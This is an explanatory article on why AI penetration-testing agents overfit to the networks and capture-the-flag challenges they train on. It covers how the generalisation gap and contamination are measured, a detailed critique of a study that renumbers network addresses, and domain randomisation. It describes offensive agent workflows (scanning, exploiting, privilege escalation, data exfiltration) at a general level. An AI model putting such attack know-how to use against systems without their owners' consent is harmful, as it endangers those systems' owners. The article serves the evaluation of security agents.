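# Overfitting of offensive security agents to their training targets: why it happens and how it is measured

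## What does it mean for an attack agent to be locked in to its training target?

An offensive security agent, or attack agent, is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to break into a computer system. Researchers build these agents largely to automate penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides a typical test into five stages: discovering the machines on a network and the services they run, scanning those services for weaknesses, exploiting one to get in, gaining higher privileges, and writing up the findings. The work is slow, and people who can do it are scarce. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes a second use, which is to give an automated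 defender an opponent to train against.

An attack agent is locked in when its success depends on features specific to the targets its developers trained or tuned it on. It may break into its practice network nineteen times out of twenty, then fail on another network that a human tester would consider nearly identical. Machine learning researchers call this problem overfitting, which means that a model learns incidental details of its training data along with, or instead of, the pattern its developers wanted it to learn. Simon and colleagues describe agents that "learn the training environment by heart".

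A target is anything an agent attacks, whether a network, a machine, an application or a single puzzle. Training on live systems would be slow and risky, so developers use a practice range, an isolated network built for training or testing attacks. Vyas and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A simulated network is a program whose rules determine how each action changes the state of imaginary machines, while an emulated network consists of virtual machines that run real software. Simulation is much faster than emulation but leaves out much more detail.

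Many tests of language models use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) defines a CTF challenge as a program or system with a deliberate vulnerability that can be exploited to recover a secret value, the flag. In one simple challenge, Dynastic, the agent receives an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and has to work out how to reverse the procedure. Scoring is easy because the agent either submits the right flag or does not.

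A language model by itself only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and limits and runs the actions it selects. Government evaluators call the harness a scaffold in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

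### Three ways of fitting an agent to a target

Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with an untrained policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make rewarded choices more likely. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent 1,000 points for breaking into a machine, 100 for gathering useful information about it, and a penalty of 10 for a wrong or illogical action, over 500 attempts of up to 100 steps each.

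Such a score does not show whether the agent succeeded through skill or coincidence. If the vulnerable program always runs on the same port (a numbered entry point on a machine), a policy that reacts to the port number earns as many points as one that recognises the program. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes traditional reinforcement learning as assuming identical environments for training and testing, so testing may never reveal that the policy relies on the port number.

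Fine-tuning starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples or rewards from a narrower task. The agent in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) began as Qwen3 4B, a small model that anyone can download. Its developers trained it first on worked solutions from automatically generated practice machines and then by reinforcement learning. The task throughout was privilege escalation on Linux, which means turning an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Because such a model already has general knowledge, its success may depend less on incidental features of the practice machines than the success of a policy trained from scratch. But the narrow training can still make the new skill depend on the weaknesses that appeared in it.

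The third route leaves the model unchanged, and the fitting happens through the developer's choices about what surrounds it. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) added components such as a store of reference text, a compressed history of past actions and a step in which the model reflects on its results. Techniques based on reflection contributed most to success. Someone who tries thirty prompts on the same ten machines and keeps the best one has selected a prompt for those ten machines, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. In a guide written for simpler tests than those of agents, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the test items among the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do. It considers many of the guide's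 practices applicable to agent tests too.

### Measuring the gap

The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss. Let S(seen) be an agent's success rate on targets from its training or tuning, and S(unseen) its success rate on comparable targets that its developers kept out of both. Then

G = S(seen) − S(unseen).

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the gap more generally. They treat an environment as a collection of versions, each fixed by a "context" such as a random seed or a list of settings. The gap is the policy's expected reward over the training contexts minus its expected reward over the test contexts. For an attack agent, the context would include addresses, ports and software versions. Zhou and colleagues apply this reward-based definition to penetration testing. Reward and success rate can differ.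 Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring, an agent that learns a good deal about a machine but never gets in still earns points, even though it counts as a failure in the success rate.

Either way, the agent must attack the unseen target with its parameters fixed, which is called frozen evaluation. If the agent can practise on the new target first, the result instead measures how quickly it adapts, which Zhou and colleagues report separately.

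An invented example shows what we can and cannot learn from the gap. A developer trains an agent on practice range A, freezes it, and runs it a hundred times each against A and a new range, B. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the agent on B, with the same amount of practice, and tests that copy on B. This last test is the same-target check. The table shows three possible outcomes, all with invented figures.

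| Explanation | Seen: trained on A, tested on A | Unseen: trained on A, tested on B | Same-target check: trained on B, tested on B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never learned | 4% | 3% | 5% | 1 point |
| The agent learned only its target | 92% | 11% | 90% | 81 points |
| The new target is harder | 92% | 11% | 14% | 81 points |

The agent that never learned has the smallest gap. Kirk and colleagues point out this flaw in the measure, since a policy that acts at random will tend to have a gap of zero. The other two agents have the same gap for different reasons. The agent that learned only its target could have done well on range B, as the 90% shows, but failed there because it trained elsewhere. Where the new target is harder, even training directly on B achieves little, so the 81-point gap mostly reflects how hard B is.

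Writing C for the same-target check, the gap splits into two parts:

G = [S(seen) − C] + [C − S(unseen)].

The first bracket reflects the difference in difficulty between the ranges, and the second reflects the points lost by training on the wrong one. They are 2 and 79 points for the agent that learned only its target, and 78 and 3 points for the agent with the harder target. Real cases will often fall between these two. A longer training run or a better algorithm might also raise a low C, so "harder" here means harder for this method with this much training.

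In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) run a check of this kind, which they call a "sanity check", on one of their agents. They train the agent for 1,000 episodes on one network, then test it for 500 episodes on the same network with learning switched off. They also run an agent that picks randomly among the valid actions, as a floor for comparison. Their check shows whether the agent can learn a network at all. Running it on the unseen network, as in the invented example, also gives evidence about how difficult that network is.

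A difference in difficulty between two sets of challenges can produce a large gap in an agent's scores even without lock-in. When choosing challenges for their experiments, Honarvar and colleagues ran several leading models of the time, without tuning them, on the Python challenges in two public collections, InterCode and Cybench. The models reliably solved 19 of 20 from InterCode and 2 of 18 from Cybench. If someone had tuned an agent on InterCode and tested it on Cybench, a drop from 95% to 11% would have looked like severe overfitting.

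Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score on the test environments as the main result, and using the gap between training and test scores to break ties or to help users who need assurance that performance will hold up in deployment.

### From a renumbered copy to a live system

How much performance an agent loses on a new target depends partly on how much that target differs from the one it trained on. This difference can be roughly gauged by how much of the learned attack would still work if the agent recognised the situation.

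The smallest shift is a renamed or renumbered copy of the training target. The machines and their weaknesses stay the same, but the machines have new addresses. Lukáš and colleagues isolate this change in their main experiment. For a CTF challenge, the equivalent is the same program with its variables renamed.

The next case is a new instance of a known vulnerability family, a group of weaknesses that can be exploited by the same kind of attack though their details differ. (Honarvar and colleagues use "family" to mean one challenge and its rewritten copies.) Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains on a machine with a vulnerable copy of Drupal, a program for managing websites, and later meets the same flaw on a machine where Drupal uses a different port and the operating system is a different version. The attack that worked before should work again, but the agent's scans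 return different text. When Zhou and colleagues trained an existing agent on one such machine, it did significantly worse on another without retraining.

Recognising familiar weaknesses is not enough when an agent meets a new vulnerability family. If an agent has practised on machines with careless file permissions and then meets one whose only weakness is a reused password, the attack it learned will not work. The finished agent in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* solved 93.3% of its test tasks, and all its failures were in the one family that its developers had withheld from training.

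A new application or network can change both the weaknesses and the order in which an agent must exploit them. For example, an agent trained on a five-machine office network might then face eight machines running different services, with the valuable data behind a different firewall. Simon and colleagues built a simulator that makes such changes between training episodes.

Switching benchmarks, for instance from InterCode to Cybench, can change the type of puzzle, the wording of the instructions and the difficulty at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any drop in performance.

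The largest shift is to a live system, such as a company's working web server. Zhou and colleagues call the differences between training environments and the real world the "reality gap". To illustrate it, they used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look up real machines that might have the Drupal flaw. The machines differed in their ports and operating systems, and had open services unrelated to the flaw. Zhou and colleagues ran their own tests on virtual machines to avoid unpredictable effects on real ones.

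This order is only approximate. Some benchmarks resemble each other closely, and a copy of a program can be scrambled so heavily that it is harder than a new challenge, even though the underlying attack is the same. Kirk and colleagues make a coarser distinction that is easier to apply, between test environments from the same source as the training environments and those from a different source. A new network from the generator that made the training networks counts as coming from the same source. A systematic difference between the two sources is a distribution shift, and good results on environments from the training source are weak evidence of how an agent will perform on environments from a different one.

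### Lock-in and contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. CTF challenges are a particular concern because, as Honarvar and colleagues note, many come from public competitions, and a language model's training data may include the published solutions. People easily confuse contamination with lock-in, and both can make an agent look more capable than it is. But lock-in widens the gap by lowering the score on unseen targets, while contamination hides the gap by raising the score on targets that only appear to be unseen. In the invented example, if a solution to range B had been posted online and entered the training data of the agent that learned only its target, the agent's 11% might become 90%. G would then shrink to 2 points, and the agent would seem general when it had only memorised a second target.

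Lock-in and contamination can each occur without the other. A policy trained from scratch in a simulator has been trained on no text, yet it can depend entirely on one network's layout. A language model may have been trained on the solution to a challenge and also be able to solve it unaided. The distinction is less clear for a benchmark's format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts training on the format, as well as on the contents, as a contamination risk, but dependence on a format also closely resembles lock-in.

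Keeping test data secret helps prevent contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason, starting with fields other than security. But a locked-in agent will still pass a secret test if the hidden targets come from the same template as its training targets.

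A company that buys automated penetration testing needs an agent that works on its own network, and a vendor's benchmark score may not show whether it will. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), a summary of a statistical report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the expected score across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and the buyer's network may be unlike anything in it. If the agent then reports no vulnerabilities, the network could be secure, or the agent could be unable to find the flaws in it. A private test range guards against contamination, but it can detect lock-in only if it also resembles the buyer's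 systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft method for building such tailored assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

When organizations assess the risk from AI attackers, contamination leads them to overstate what a model could do to a system whose weaknesses nobody has published. Lock-in can lead them to understate the threat if they rely on a frozen agent's 11%, because a capable attacker may be able to build a copy of the victim's network and train the agent on it. In that case, the 90% from the same-target check is the better guide.

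The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must draw out a model's abilities with methods that match those of potential misusers, such as adapting the harness, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The code also requires evidence that test results carry over to real conditions (external validity). An assessor who tunes an agent on the same range used for the reported score may meet the first requirement but fail the second.

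## What happens when only the network addresses change?

Renumbering a network is the smallest of the changes described above. Companies do it routinely, and a human tester would hardly notice.

Changing only the addresses also isolates their effect, because the machines' software, weaknesses and connections stay the same. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested agents that defend a simulated network. All of them did worse on unseen networks, and how much worse depended on the kind of change. In March 2026, Lukáš and colleagues studied attack agents and changed only the addresses. They made six copies of one simulated company network, each with different addresses, then trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth.

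### One network, six sets of addresses

The study uses NetSecGame, a free simulator in which agents attack or defend imaginary networks. Its company network has five staff computers in one subnetwork and five servers in another. A router connects the two, and its firewall lets the staff computers reach only three of the servers. The attacking agent starts each episode in control of a machine on the internet and a random staff computer. To win, it must get into the server subnetwork, find the server that holds the valuable data, gain access to that server and send the data to the internet machine within 100 steps.

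The agent sees only what it has discovered so far, such as machines, the services they run and the data on them. It can take five types of action: scanning a network, looking for services on a machine, exploiting a service, searching a machine for data and copying data out. Every action needs specific addresses, such as a source and a target, so even an agent that has learned sound general tactics must name a particular machine at each step.

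An agent gains 100 points for a win, loses 1 for each step, and loses a further 10 if the episode fails. The best possible total is 95, for an attack that succeeds in five steps. Lukáš and colleagues estimate that the network can be in about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ states and that the attacker has 1,034 possible actions. An agent can visit only a tiny fraction of those states in training, so it has to generalise even to do well on a network it has already seen.

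### How a learned policy comes to depend on addresses

The agent that fails most clearly in the study is DDQN (Double Deep Q-Network). The simulator gives it a structured text description of the current situation, including the network addresses. A small pretrained language model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a neural network converts the vector into a Q-value for each action. A Q-value estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent then takes the valid action with the highest Q-value.

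During training, the algorithm nudges each Q-value towards a target. In simplified form, for an action a in state s that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this target depends on why the network gave an action a high value.

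A policy can therefore come to rely on an address in the same way as on a port number. If the valuable data is always on the database server, at 192.168.1.3, a policy that targets that address gets as much reward as one that identifies the database server. If training uses five sets of addresses, the first policy needs a separate rule for each set. A neural network with more than a thousand hidden units can easily store five rules, but none of them applies to a sixth set of addresses.

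Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They write what the agent observes as

observation = h(f(s), g(s)),

where s is the true state, f extracts features that mean the same thing in every version of the environment, g extracts features that change from version to version, and h combines the two. For a renumbered network, f would cover the machines' services and connections, and g would cover their addresses.

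In the simplest case Song and colleagues consider, f and g each carry enough information to choose the best action, and the policy is a weighted sum of the two, with weight α on f and 1 − α on g. Every value of α gives optimal behaviour on a single training version, but only α = 1 does so across all versions. They show that in a one-step version of the task, some overfitting is unavoidable because gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g. In their experiments with a longer version, the gap grew as they added more irrelevant inputs, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number.

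Song and colleagues also found the effect in a video game, Sonic the Hedgehog. Their agent relied heavily on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which change as the player advances through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target score in training. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of neural network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Addresses are harder to deal with because an attack agent has to use them to act, so it can't ignore them.

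DDQN won every episode on all five training networks and none on the sixth, a generalisation gap of 100 points. To find out why, Lukáš and colleagues took states from the same network under four address ranges, converted them into vectors and plotted them with UMAP, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping similar points close together. The states formed a separate cluster for each address range. The agent treated a familiar situation as a new one when the addresses changed, and its Q-values there were nearly random.

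The plot is good evidence that the vectors contain the addresses, but weaker evidence that the addresses caused the failure, because a neural network can learn to ignore part of its input. The study does not include a direct test, which would be to replace every address with a neutral placeholder before the conversion, retrain DDQN and see whether it then won on the sixth network.

Addresses might also have interfered with the agent's output. Lukáš and colleagues describe DDQN in one place as having a fixed list of actions with one Q-value for each. If an entry in that list meant "search this server" during training, the same entry might refer to a different machine after renumbering. Elsewhere they describe the agent as scoring each action from that action's own vector, which would make this less of a problem.

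A more serious inconsistency is that the 100% conflicts with a later analysis of the agents' behaviour, in which Lukáš and colleagues report a win rate of zero for DDQN on a seen network. If the later figure is right, the gap on that network is also zero, and DDQN resembles the agent in the earlier invented example that never learned. The two figures could both be correct, because DDQN trained on the five networks one after another and may have mastered each, then lost that skill while training on the next. This is a common problem in neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting. But Lukáš and colleagues do not mention this possibility, and until they explain the discrepancy, the fall from 100% to 0% is less reliable evidence than it appears.

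### What the other agents do about addresses

The table gives each agent's win rate on the sixth network, with a figure for a seen network where the study has one.

| Agent | How it handles addresses | Unseen network | Seen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Ignores them | 6.0% | Not given |
| DDQN | Reads them as text | 0% | 100% or 0% |
| DQN, one memory | Replaces them with 12 numerical features | 2.1% | 25.2% (separate agent, trained on one network) |
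| DQN, two memories | Same 12 features | 2.5% or 3.1% | 35.4% (separate agent, trained on one network) |
| Role-based Q-learning | Replaces them with descriptions of machines | 65.5% | 95% or more in four of five training runs |
| MAML | Same 12 features, plus practice on the test network | 40.0% | Not given |
| Reptile | Same 12 features, plus practice on the test network | 2.8% | Not given |
| LLM-BERT | Reads them as text and fills them in with fine-tuned models | 51.6% | 52.2% |
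| ReAct (prompted language model) | Reads them as text in its prompt | 95.1% | No training |

Role-based Q-learning, which Lukáš and colleagues call the conceptual agent, puts a translator between the agent and the simulator. When the agent finds a machine, the translator labels it by its known properties, such as whether the agent controls it and which services it offers. The agent learns a table of Q-values for these labels and chooses, say, to search a controlled machine that runs a certain service. The translator converts the choice back into an address. If several machines share a label, the translator typically picks one at random, which can waste steps. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the agent won an average of 65.5% of its episodes on the sixth network.

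MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) is designed to make an agent adapt quickly. In training, the agent practises on a network for 30 episodes, updating its parameters three times, and then plays ten more. The algorithm adjusts the starting parameters so that the agent does better in those last ten. At test time, the agent practised on the sixth network for 150 episodes, then won 40% of the 350 that counted. The 40% partly measures how well the agent learns a new network, because this was not a frozen evaluation.

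Reptile used the same features, neural network and kind of practice, but a simpler rule for adjusting the starting parameters. The rule moves them towards the parameters reached after practice on each network. Reptile won 2.8% of the time, and its win rate rose and fell throughout training without lasting improvement. Practice on the test network was therefore not enough by itself to make up for poor starting parameters.

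The most successful agent was not trained on any of the six networks. It used ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to reason in writing before it acts, with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Each prompt contained the rules of the game, a description of the current state, examples of valid actions, and the agent's last ten actions with their results. The agent won 250 of 263 episodes, in an average of 28 steps.

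ReAct receives the same addresses as DDQN but probably uses them differently. A language model can treat an address in the prompt as a label to copy from one place to another, in which case changing the address makes no important difference. In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct reached the limit on invalid actions, so it may have failed more often at producing a usable action than at planning an attack.

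LLM-BERT was designed to behave like ReAct while using fewer resources. The same large model analyses the situation, but smaller fine-tuned models choose the type of action and fill in the addresses. These smaller models were trained on 13,109 actions that ReAct had taken on the five training networks. LLM-BERT won 52.2% of its episodes on a seen network and 51.6% on the unseen sixth network, a gap of 0.6 points. This is the smallest gap for any trained agent whose score on the seen network is undisputed, but LLM-BERT won little more than half as often as ReAct.

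LLM-BERT may also have had some difficulty with the new addresses that its win rate doesn't show. Its wins took an average of 13 steps on the seen network and 29 on the sixth. But the seen figure comes from only one of the five training networks, the fifth, where ReAct's own wins had been unusually short, at about 9 useful actions each compared with 14 to 19 on the other four. LLM-BERT may have been faster on the fifth network because its training examples from there were better, or because attacks there happened to be easier to complete quickly.

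### Why addresses cannot be the whole explanation

The two Deep Q-Network (DQN) agents are the main problem for the view that the agents fail because they depend on addresses. They also learn Q-values, but their input contains no addresses. For each possible action, they receive 12 numbers: three about the source machine, six about the target and three about the whole network. These include the number of services on the target, whether the agent already controls it, and the share of known machines the agent controls.

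If those numbers contain no information about the addresses, renumbering the network doesn't change DQN's input, and a frozen DQN agent should do as well on the sixth network as on the other five. Yet both versions won only 2% to 3% of their episodes there, less than the 6% an agent wins by choosing at random. Lukáš and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle to generalise even without address information, but there are several other explanations.

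The agents that scored 2% to 3% on the new network may have performed poorly even on the networks they trained on. They trained on five networks, while the scores of 25.2% and 35.4% on seen networks come from separate agents, each trained and tested on a single network. The comparison therefore changes both the number of training networks and whether the test network is new. In the later analysis of behaviour, the one-memory agent also did worse than random choice on a seen network, at about the same rate as on the sixth, which suggests that the number of training networks matters a good deal.

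Freezing the agents also lowered their win rates. During training, an agent sometimes takes a random action to explore. The two agents trained on a single network were winning 47.6% and 51.5% of their episodes with these random actions, but only 25.2% and 35.4% on the same network without them. An agent that always takes its top-rated action can get stuck in a loop until time runs out, and an occasional random action may free it. The agents trained on five networks were winning 37.2% and 34.6% at the end of training, so part of their fall to 2% or 3% may have come from freezing and not from the new addresses.

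DQN may have needed more training. It had 1,000 episodes on each network, while the role-based agent averaged about 66,000. MAML used the same 12 features as DQN and won 40%, which suggests that the features contain enough information for a reasonable attack. But MAML had 100,000 training episodes to DQN's 5,000, as well as practice on the test network, so this comparison cannot show how much each advantage helped.

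Finally, addresses might still have affected the agent's choices indirectly. If two actions have identical features, the agent has no basis for choosing between them and may take whichever comes first in the list. Renumbering could change the order of that list.

The role-based agent may have a similar weakness. In four of its five training runs it reached a 95% win rate with learning switched off, but it won only 65.5% of the time on the sixth network. Part of that gap probably comes from stopping each run as soon as it hit 95%, which favours lucky readings. But the translator also puts a counter in each machine's name, as in host0 and host1. If the counter follows the order of the addresses, renumbering the network could swap two machines' names, and the agent would apply what it had learned about one to the other. The agent also chooses at random between machines that fit the same description,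 which makes its results vary, but that would affect seen networks too.

The results suggest that hiding addresses from an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to cope with new ones. ReAct won 95% of the time with every address visible, and DQN almost always lost even though the addresses were hidden from it. Dependence on addresses is still the simplest explanation for DDQN's failure, provided that DDQN did master the training networks.

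### How far the comparison can be trusted

The agents also received very different amounts of help, as Lukáš and colleagues acknowledge. DDQN got a full list of the game's actions at the start. The role-based agent had hand-written filters that removed pointless actions, such as scanning the same machine twice, and a richer reward that penalised it for getting stuck. MAML and Reptile trained on the test network, and their episodes varied the goal as well as the starting machine. The language model could draw on what it had learned from its training text. The study compares complete designs, so ReAct's lead over the role-based agent doesn't show that reading addresses is better than removing them.

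ReAct's developers may also have fitted it to the simulator without training it. In *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues experimented to find the best agent design and language model for network attacks, and the 2026 study reuses their ReAct prompts. Selecting an agent this way can overfit it to its practice targets. Testing on a renumbered copy of a NetSecGame network can't show whether the prompts would work as well in a different simulator.

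The study also reports its DQN results inconsistently. One table gives the two-memory DQN agent's win rate on the sixth network as 2.47%, and another gives it as 3.07%. The 2.47% is probably right, because the average drop given in the text depends on it, and 3.07 is the margin printed beside it in the first table. The text also says the main comparison table omits the DQN results, but the table includes them.

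The role-based agent's average reward is a bigger problem. It is 620.83 in one place and 62.0 in another, and Lukáš and colleagues cite the 62.0 as evidence that the agent performs well. But the agent's own training reward gave it 1,000 points for a win and took away 100 for running out of time. On that scale, a 65.53% win rate produces

0.6553 × 1,000 − 0.3447 × 100 = 620.83,

exactly the larger figure. The 62.0 looks like the same number divided by ten. Under the simulator's own scoring, which reproduces the figures for MAML and Reptile, the role-based agent would average about −5. That is close to LLM-BERT's −6.5 and far below ReAct's 63.9.

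The ± figures for ReAct's win rate (95 ± 22) and LLM-BERT's (51.60 ± 3.16) measure different things. ReAct's 22 is the spread of individual results, while LLM-BERT's 3.16 is a standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of episodes grows. ReAct's standard error would be about 1.3 points. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that ReAct may be sensitive to chance, but any agent that wins 95% of its episodes will have a spread of about 22 points when each win counts as 100 and each loss as 0.

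Even a correct standard error measures only the variation between repeated attempts on one network. The study tested a single held-out set of addresses, and another set might have given different results. ReAct's results on the five training networks suggest that the choice of addresses could matter. While Lukáš and colleagues were collecting examples for LLM-BERT, ReAct won 142 episodes on the first network and 199 on the fifth. If it made the same number of attempts on each, its success rate varied considerably between networks that differed only in their addresses, even though it had not trained on any of them.

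More held-out sets would take little work to produce. Stratosphere IPS's *Configuration*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes a setting that assigns new addresses at the start of an episode without changing the network's structure. Developers could use the same setting to vary the addresses throughout training. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, an announcement of a newer release, explains that researchers can now fix the random seed for this step and give every agent the same new addresses. The release also preserves the relative distances between machines when it renumbers them. If that refers to the numerical spacing of their addresses, a policy that has learned to attack the third address in a range could still pass the test.

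## Does training on many varied networks solve the problem?

If the network addresses change in every training episode, a policy that targets one address stops earning rewards. Developers can also vary the ports, software, number of machines and connections between them. Agents trained this way do much better on new networks than agents trained on a single network. But most of the evidence comes from test networks that differ from the training networks only in ways that also varied during training.

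### The habit of testing on the training network

For years, few researchers varied the networks they used. When Vyas and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, researchers most commonly tested an agent in the environment where it had trained.

The simulators of the time encouraged training on a single fixed network. NASim (Network Attack Simulator) models a network's machines, services and firewalls, and researchers usually trained agents on one network at a time. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Schwartz and Kurniawati trained agents for two minutes in custom scenarios and tested them in those same scenarios. Every algorithm found a way to reach all the sensitive machines. This shows that one algorithm can learn several networks, but not that a policy learned on one network works on another. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim (2021) also used a fixed network.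 According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), CyberBattleSim's attacker can only connect to a machine, exploit it remotely or exploit it locally.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) criticised the usual measure of success, which was how many training steps an agent needed to learn the best route through one network. An agent can do well on that measure by memorising the route. In early tests for *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024), agents trained on one scenario stopped scanning it, because each scan lost them a point and they had already memorised where the weaknesses were.

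### Domain randomisation and meta-learning

Domain randomisation means changing features of the environment at random during training. It comes from robotics, where developers vary the lighting and textures in a simulator so that the real world will look to the robot like one more variation. In the language of contexts introduced earlier, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[R(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c),

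where R(π, c) is the policy's expected reward on network c, and p(c) is the distribution that produces the training networks. A policy that relies on a port number loses reward whenever p(c) produces a network with a different port.

Meta-learning means training an agent to adapt quickly, as in the MAML method that Lukáš and colleagues tested on a renumbered network. Let θ be the agent's starting parameters and Jᵢ(θ) its expected reward on network i. Practice on network i, the inner loop, changes the parameters to

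θᵢ = θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ).

The outer loop then adjusts the starting parameters:

θ ← θ + β∇ Σ Jᵢ(θᵢ).

Here ∇ is the direction of steepest improvement in θ, and α and β set the size of each step. The outer loop scores the parameters after practice, so it doesn't directly reward an agent for doing well on first contact with a target.

### Rearranging the same machines

Becker and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how much variety an agent needs. They extended NASim with three scenarios, each requiring a different attack: exploiting vulnerable services, intercepting a password, and cracking a weakly protected password that also works on a second machine. Every network had four machines besides the attacker's, some of them empty. Rearranging the four, which is equivalent to swapping their addresses, gives 4! = 24 permutations.

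The most successful algorithm was A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), which runs several copies of an agent in parallel and pools what they learn. Becker and colleagues trained it on 12 permutations and tested it on the other 12. If it failed on any of those, they moved one permutation from the test set to the training set and trained again.

| Scenario | Distinct layouts among the 24 permutations | Training permutations needed to solve all 24 |
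|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable services | 24 | 20 |
| Intercepted password | 12 | 12 |
| Reused password | 12 | 18 |

The first row is the most informative. The agent had to practise on five-sixths of the possible arrangements before it could handle the rest.

The other two scenarios each contain two empty machines, and swapping them changes nothing, so each layout appears twice. A layout is new to the agent only if both copies are in the test set. If the split was random, about three layouts would be new in the intercepted-password scenario and, on average, fewer than one in the reused-password scenario. Becker and colleagues had also chosen the agents' settings from 1,296 combinations by training on all 24 permutations, so the test permutations had already influenced those settings.

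More variety did not stop overfitting either. When Becker and colleagues trained agents on 22 of the vulnerable-services permutations, they saw clear overfitting after a million steps.

The algorithm mattered as much as the number of permutations. DQN could learn one permutation, but none of 384 versions with different settings could learn two. Becker and colleagues think each change of network undid what the agent had learned on the previous one, which resembles the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. A3C may have avoided this because it trained on its permutations in parallel.

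One A3C agent solved all 72 permutations of the three scenarios, but it needed 200 million training steps, compared with 8 million for agents that learned a single scenario. It also attacked less efficiently, averaging 11.6 actions in the intercepted-password scenario, compared with 6.5 for the agent trained only on that scenario.

None of these agents can attack a network of a different size, and Becker and colleagues expect an agent trained in one scenario to do badly in another without retraining. The rewards help explain why. In the vulnerable-services scenario, the agent loses a point for intercepting traffic and never gets a password from it, so however the machines are arranged, it learns to avoid an action it would need in other scenarios.

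### One vulnerability on many machines

Zhou and colleagues combined domain randomisation with meta-learning in December 2024. Their framework, GAP (Generalizable Autonomous Pentesting), first trains an agent to break into a virtual machine with a known vulnerability and records its scan results. A language model, GLM-4, uses this record and the official description of the vulnerability to write plausible scan results for other machines with the same flaw but, for example, a different port or operating system version. Once experts have checked these results, the agent trains on the imagined machines using the meta-learning algorithm MAML.

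The first test measured zero-shot transfer, another name for frozen evaluation on new targets. Zhou and colleagues used 20 vulnerabilities and built three altered machines for each. They compared GAP with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that GAP builds on, and with April, an earlier agent designed to choose among many actions.

| Agent | Success on altered machines | Gap in reward between original and altered machines |
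|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
| GAP, 3 imagined machines | 83% | 172 |
| GAP, 5 imagined machines | 92% | 52 |
| GAP, 8 imagined machines | 91% | 61 |

A few variations produced most of the improvement, and going from five to eight added nothing. But each agent was trained and tested on the same single vulnerability, so the same attack always worked. A policy that ignored the scans and always launched that attack might score just as well. The results therefore show that irrelevant details no longer mislead GAP agents, but not that the agents can tell which attack will work on a machine.

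In the second test, which measures few-shot adaptation, agents trained on one vulnerability then practised on a machine with a different, randomly chosen one. Training on the new machine took GAP an average of 2,429 seconds, compared with 3,129 for April and 4,045 for an agent starting from scratch. These times exclude the earlier training, so it saves time overall only if one trained agent adapts to several targets.

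GAP agents also began with a higher reward on the new machine, 589 points compared with 47 for agents trained from scratch. Part of this difference may come from knowing how to gather information about an unfamiliar machine, a transferable skill that earns points even without a break-in. The reward doesn't measure how often the agents broke in. Zhou and colleagues didn't test domain randomisation and meta-learning separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

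### A new network in every episode

Since 2025, researchers have trained agents on far more networks. In a September 2025 study, Simon and colleagues modified NASim to generate a new network for every episode, with five to eight machines and a new selection of operating systems and software on each. The agent had to gain full control of two sensitive machines. It earned 100 points for each and lost one to three points per action.

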